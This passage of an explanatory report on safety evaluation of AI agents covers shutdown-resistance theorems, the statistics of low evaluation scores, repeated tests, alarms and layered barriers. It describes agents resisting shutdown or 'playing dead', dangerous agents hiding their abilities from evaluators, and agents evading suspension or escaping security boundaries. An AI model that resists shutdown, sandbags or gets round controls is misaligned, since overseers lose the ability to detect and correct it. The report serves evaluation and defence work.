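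- In the new environment, no other state may be almost identical to being shut down.

The second condition rules out "playing dead". Gunter and colleagues add a state to the environment in which the agent collects almost no reward and has a tiny chance of escaping at each step. Actions that used to lead to shutdown now lead to this state. The new environment can be arbitrarily close to the old one, yet near-optimal agents never shut down in it.

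If an agent has a one in a thousand chance of leaving the "off" state at each step, an observer who watches for 100 steps has about a 90% chance of seeing it stay there the whole time (calculated here). An evaluator therefore needs to check that the agent can't leave that state, not just that it has stopped moving.

The second theorem is about one fixed agent, such as a language model whose weights don't change. It limits how fast the probability of eventual shutdown can fall as the environment changes:

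fall in probability ≤ size of the change × n × h × (1 + h), where h = 1/(1 − λ)

Here n is the number of shutdown states. λ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of transition probabilities between the states where the agent hasn't shut down but can still reach shutdown. It is close to 1 if the agent may spend a long time in those states. The size of the change combines changes in the transition probabilities and in the embeddings the model uses to represent each state.

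The theorem requires the agent's action probabilities to vary smoothly with those embeddings, and it applies only to sufficiently small changes. Suppose there is one shutdown state and the size of the change is 0.0001. If λ is 0.9 and the theorem covers a change of that size, the probability of shutdown can fall by at most 1.1 percentage points. If λ is 0.99, the formula gives a maximum fall of more than 100 points, which places no limit on the actual fall. Both figures were calculated for this report.

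Gunter and colleagues acknowledge that the permitted changes may be too small to be useful. Their definition of safety is also weak, because it allows an agent to resist shutdown for a while, or do harm, before it shuts down. More capable models may be harder to cover, since they can better distinguish a test from real use and their embeddings for the two will be further apart, though evaluators can measure that distance.

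A limit on a listed harm can carry over to another environment more simply if it covers only the time up to a deadline. Suppose two environments have the same states and actions, and no action changes the probability of any set of next states by more than η from one environment to the other. Each step then adds at most η to the chance that events turn out differently. Over T steps, the highest probability of the harm that any policy could cause differs between the environments by at most T × η (derived here). If T is 1,000 and η is 0.00001, the difference is at most one percentage point. But if a door is locked in one environment and open in the other, η is 1 and this bound is useless.

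### How much a low score should count

Suppose an evaluator thinks that 10% of agents like this one are dangerous. Suppose also that 90% of the safe agents get a low score, and that 30% of the dangerous ones do too, perhaps because the world model leaves out an option. If some dangerous agents also hide their abilities, the 30% might rise to 80%. The table shows what would happen with 1,000 agents.

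| | Dangerous agents with a low score | Safe agents with a low score | Chance that a low-scoring agent is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hiding | 30 of 100 | 810 of 900 | 3.6% |
| Hiding | 80 of 100 | 810 of 900 | 9.0% |

Without hiding, a safe agent is three times as likely as a dangerous one to get a low score, so a low score is useful evidence of safety. Hiding reduces that ratio to 1.125, and the evaluator then learns almost nothing from a low score.

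For the chance of danger to be 0.1%, a safe agent would have to be 111 times as likely as a dangerous one to get a low score, so fewer than one dangerous agent in a hundred could score low. Exact calculations might achieve this ratio for simple agents in closed environments, but the errors in published estimates of effective empowerment make it implausible for language model agents at the moment.

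High scores can be stronger evidence in this example. If nobody hides, 70 dangerous agents and 90 safe ones score high, so a high-scoring agent has a 44% chance of being dangerous. That is a good reason to investigate the agent, but not enough to conclude that it is dangerous.

All of these percentages are invented, and the result depends heavily on the share of agents assumed to be dangerous before scoring. If half of all agents were dangerous, an agent with a low score would still have a 25% chance of being dangerous, even without hiding.

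An evaluator could estimate the 30% by building agents known to have the dangerous ability and counting how many score low. If 6 out of 20 did, the true share could plausibly be between 12% and 54%, which would put the chance that a low-scoring agent is dangerous between about 1.5% and 6% (calculated here). Agents that become dangerous on their own might also behave differently from those that researchers build.

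### Why repeating the same test adds little

An evaluator who isn't satisfied with 3.6% might repeat the test. Repetition would help a great deal if dangerous agents scored low purely by chance each time, but not if they scored low because the world model leaves out a door, since every repeat would have the same omission.

The table (calculated here) compares two cases. In the first, all errors are independent. In the second, a flaw in the test makes 25% of dangerous agents always score low, and the rest score low by chance one time in fifteen, so 30% of dangerous agents still score low on the first test. In both cases, safe agents have an independent 90% chance of scoring low on each test.

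| Low scores in a row | Chance of danger, independent errors | Chance of danger, shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| 2 | 1.2% | 3.4% |
| 3 | 0.4% | 3.7% |
| 5 | 0.05% | 4.5% |

If the scores share a flaw, five low scores in a row are slightly more worrying than one. Safe agents sometimes get a high score by chance, but dangerous agents that benefit from the flaw never do, so with each test they make up a larger share of the agents with only low scores. This increase depends on the assumption that safe agents' high scores are random. If each agent got the same score every time, the chance that an agent with only low scores is dangerous would stay at 3.6%.

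A test with different weaknesses is much more useful. Suppose the evaluator asks each low-scoring agent to carry out a specific harmful task, and this catches 70% of the dangerous agents that the score missed. If it also wrongly flags 10% of the safe agents, an agent that passes both tests has a 1.2% chance of being dangerous.

Real use can also reveal failures that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks led to new kinds of failure that the company's existing tests hadn't captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions. Running the old tests more often probably wouldn't have found the same problems.

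### Comparing designs and permissions

A score can be useful for comparison even if its exact value is unreliable. Suppose an agent prepares ten payments a day and a clerk checks each one. Harm occurs if at least one payment reaches the wrong account in a day. The evaluator isn't sure how often the clerk catches a wrong payment, so the table gives the highest probability of harm for three possible catch rates, assuming the clerk's checks are independent (calculated here).

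| Wrong payments the clerk catches | Current design | Clerk misses half as many | Suspend the agent after the first one caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | 94% | 50% |
| 90% | 65% | 40% | 10% |
| 99% | 9.6% | 4.9% | 1% |

The values vary enormously, but suspending the agent is the best option in every row. An evaluator can therefore recommend suspension without knowing exactly how good the clerk is.

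The comparison fails if the model omits something that affects one design more than the others. If a suspended agent can carry on under another account, for example, suspension leaves the harm as likely as in the current design. The evaluator should therefore test whether an agent could get around the winning design. The evaluator should also use the same goals, horizon and level of detail for every design, since changing any of these can change the ranking.

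### Raising alarms and choosing where to test

Developers can also recompute a score after every change to an agent's weights, tools or permissions. A sudden rise may mean the agent has gained access to something new. The estimate for GPT-4o was higher when it typed valid login details than when it typed invalid ones, which suggests that recomputing the score could help detect new access.

The alarm threshold has to allow for noise. If errors in the estimates are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05 bits, and the alarm goes off at 0.15 bits above the usual level, random error would trigger it about once in 740 measurements (calculated here). But an ability the agent rarely uses might raise the score by much less than 0.15 bits, so the lack of an alarm doesn't mean nothing has changed.

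Before relying on the alarm, developers should give a test agent new permissions and check whether the alarm goes off. The alarm must also reach someone who understands it and can stop the agent. The early signs of trouble before the attack on Hugging Face didn't reach such a person.

Power calculations can also help testers decide where to look. An exact calculation for a listed harm produces the best policy for causing it, along with its probability of success. Testers can try that policy safely, for example with a disconnected valve. If it works, they have found a real danger, and if it doesn't, an error in the model.

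Testing only where scores are high would leave the model's gaps untested. Testers should also test some randomly chosen situations with low scores. If the agent could cause harm in 1% of those situations, and a test in any of that 1% would reveal it, 200 random tests would have an 87% chance of finding at least one harmful situation (calculated here).

### Putting a limit on listed harms

For a specific harm, the evaluator can calculate its attainable value directly, which gives a tighter limit than dividing a general score by the harm's weight. The safety case then needs evidence that the limit would still hold if the model contained mistakes.

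Clymer and colleagues recommend showing a margin of safety, meaning that a system is far from having a dangerous ability. They suggest testing the system on easier versions of a dangerous task. If it fails those too, small improvements are less likely to make it dangerous.

A power calculation allows a similar check. The evaluator removes the barriers in the model one at a time, then in pairs, and recalculates the attainable value each time. Suppose the robot can flood the town only if both a door lock and the software that requires an operator's approval fail. Removing either barrier alone leaves the attainable value at 0, but removing both raises it to 1.

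If two barriers each have a 1% chance of failing and fail independently, the chance that both fail is one in 10,000. If anything that breaks one also breaks the other, the chance is one in 100. Such a shared failure could happen if the same administrator account controls both the lock and the approval software. The evaluator therefore needs evidence that the barriers fail independently, as well as evidence that each one works.

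Engineers can inspect each barrier, and testers can try to get past it. OpenAI has its strongest models try to reach the internet, escape their security boundaries and contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from. Even if these attempts fail, a stronger model might still succeed, so testers need to repeat the tests as models improve.

Clymer and colleagues also want auditors to keep checking whether a safety case still holds, and to withdraw approval if it doesn't. If the warehouse's engineers put the lock and the approval software under one account after the evaluation, the limit of one in 10,000 no longer applies, even if the agent hasn't changed.
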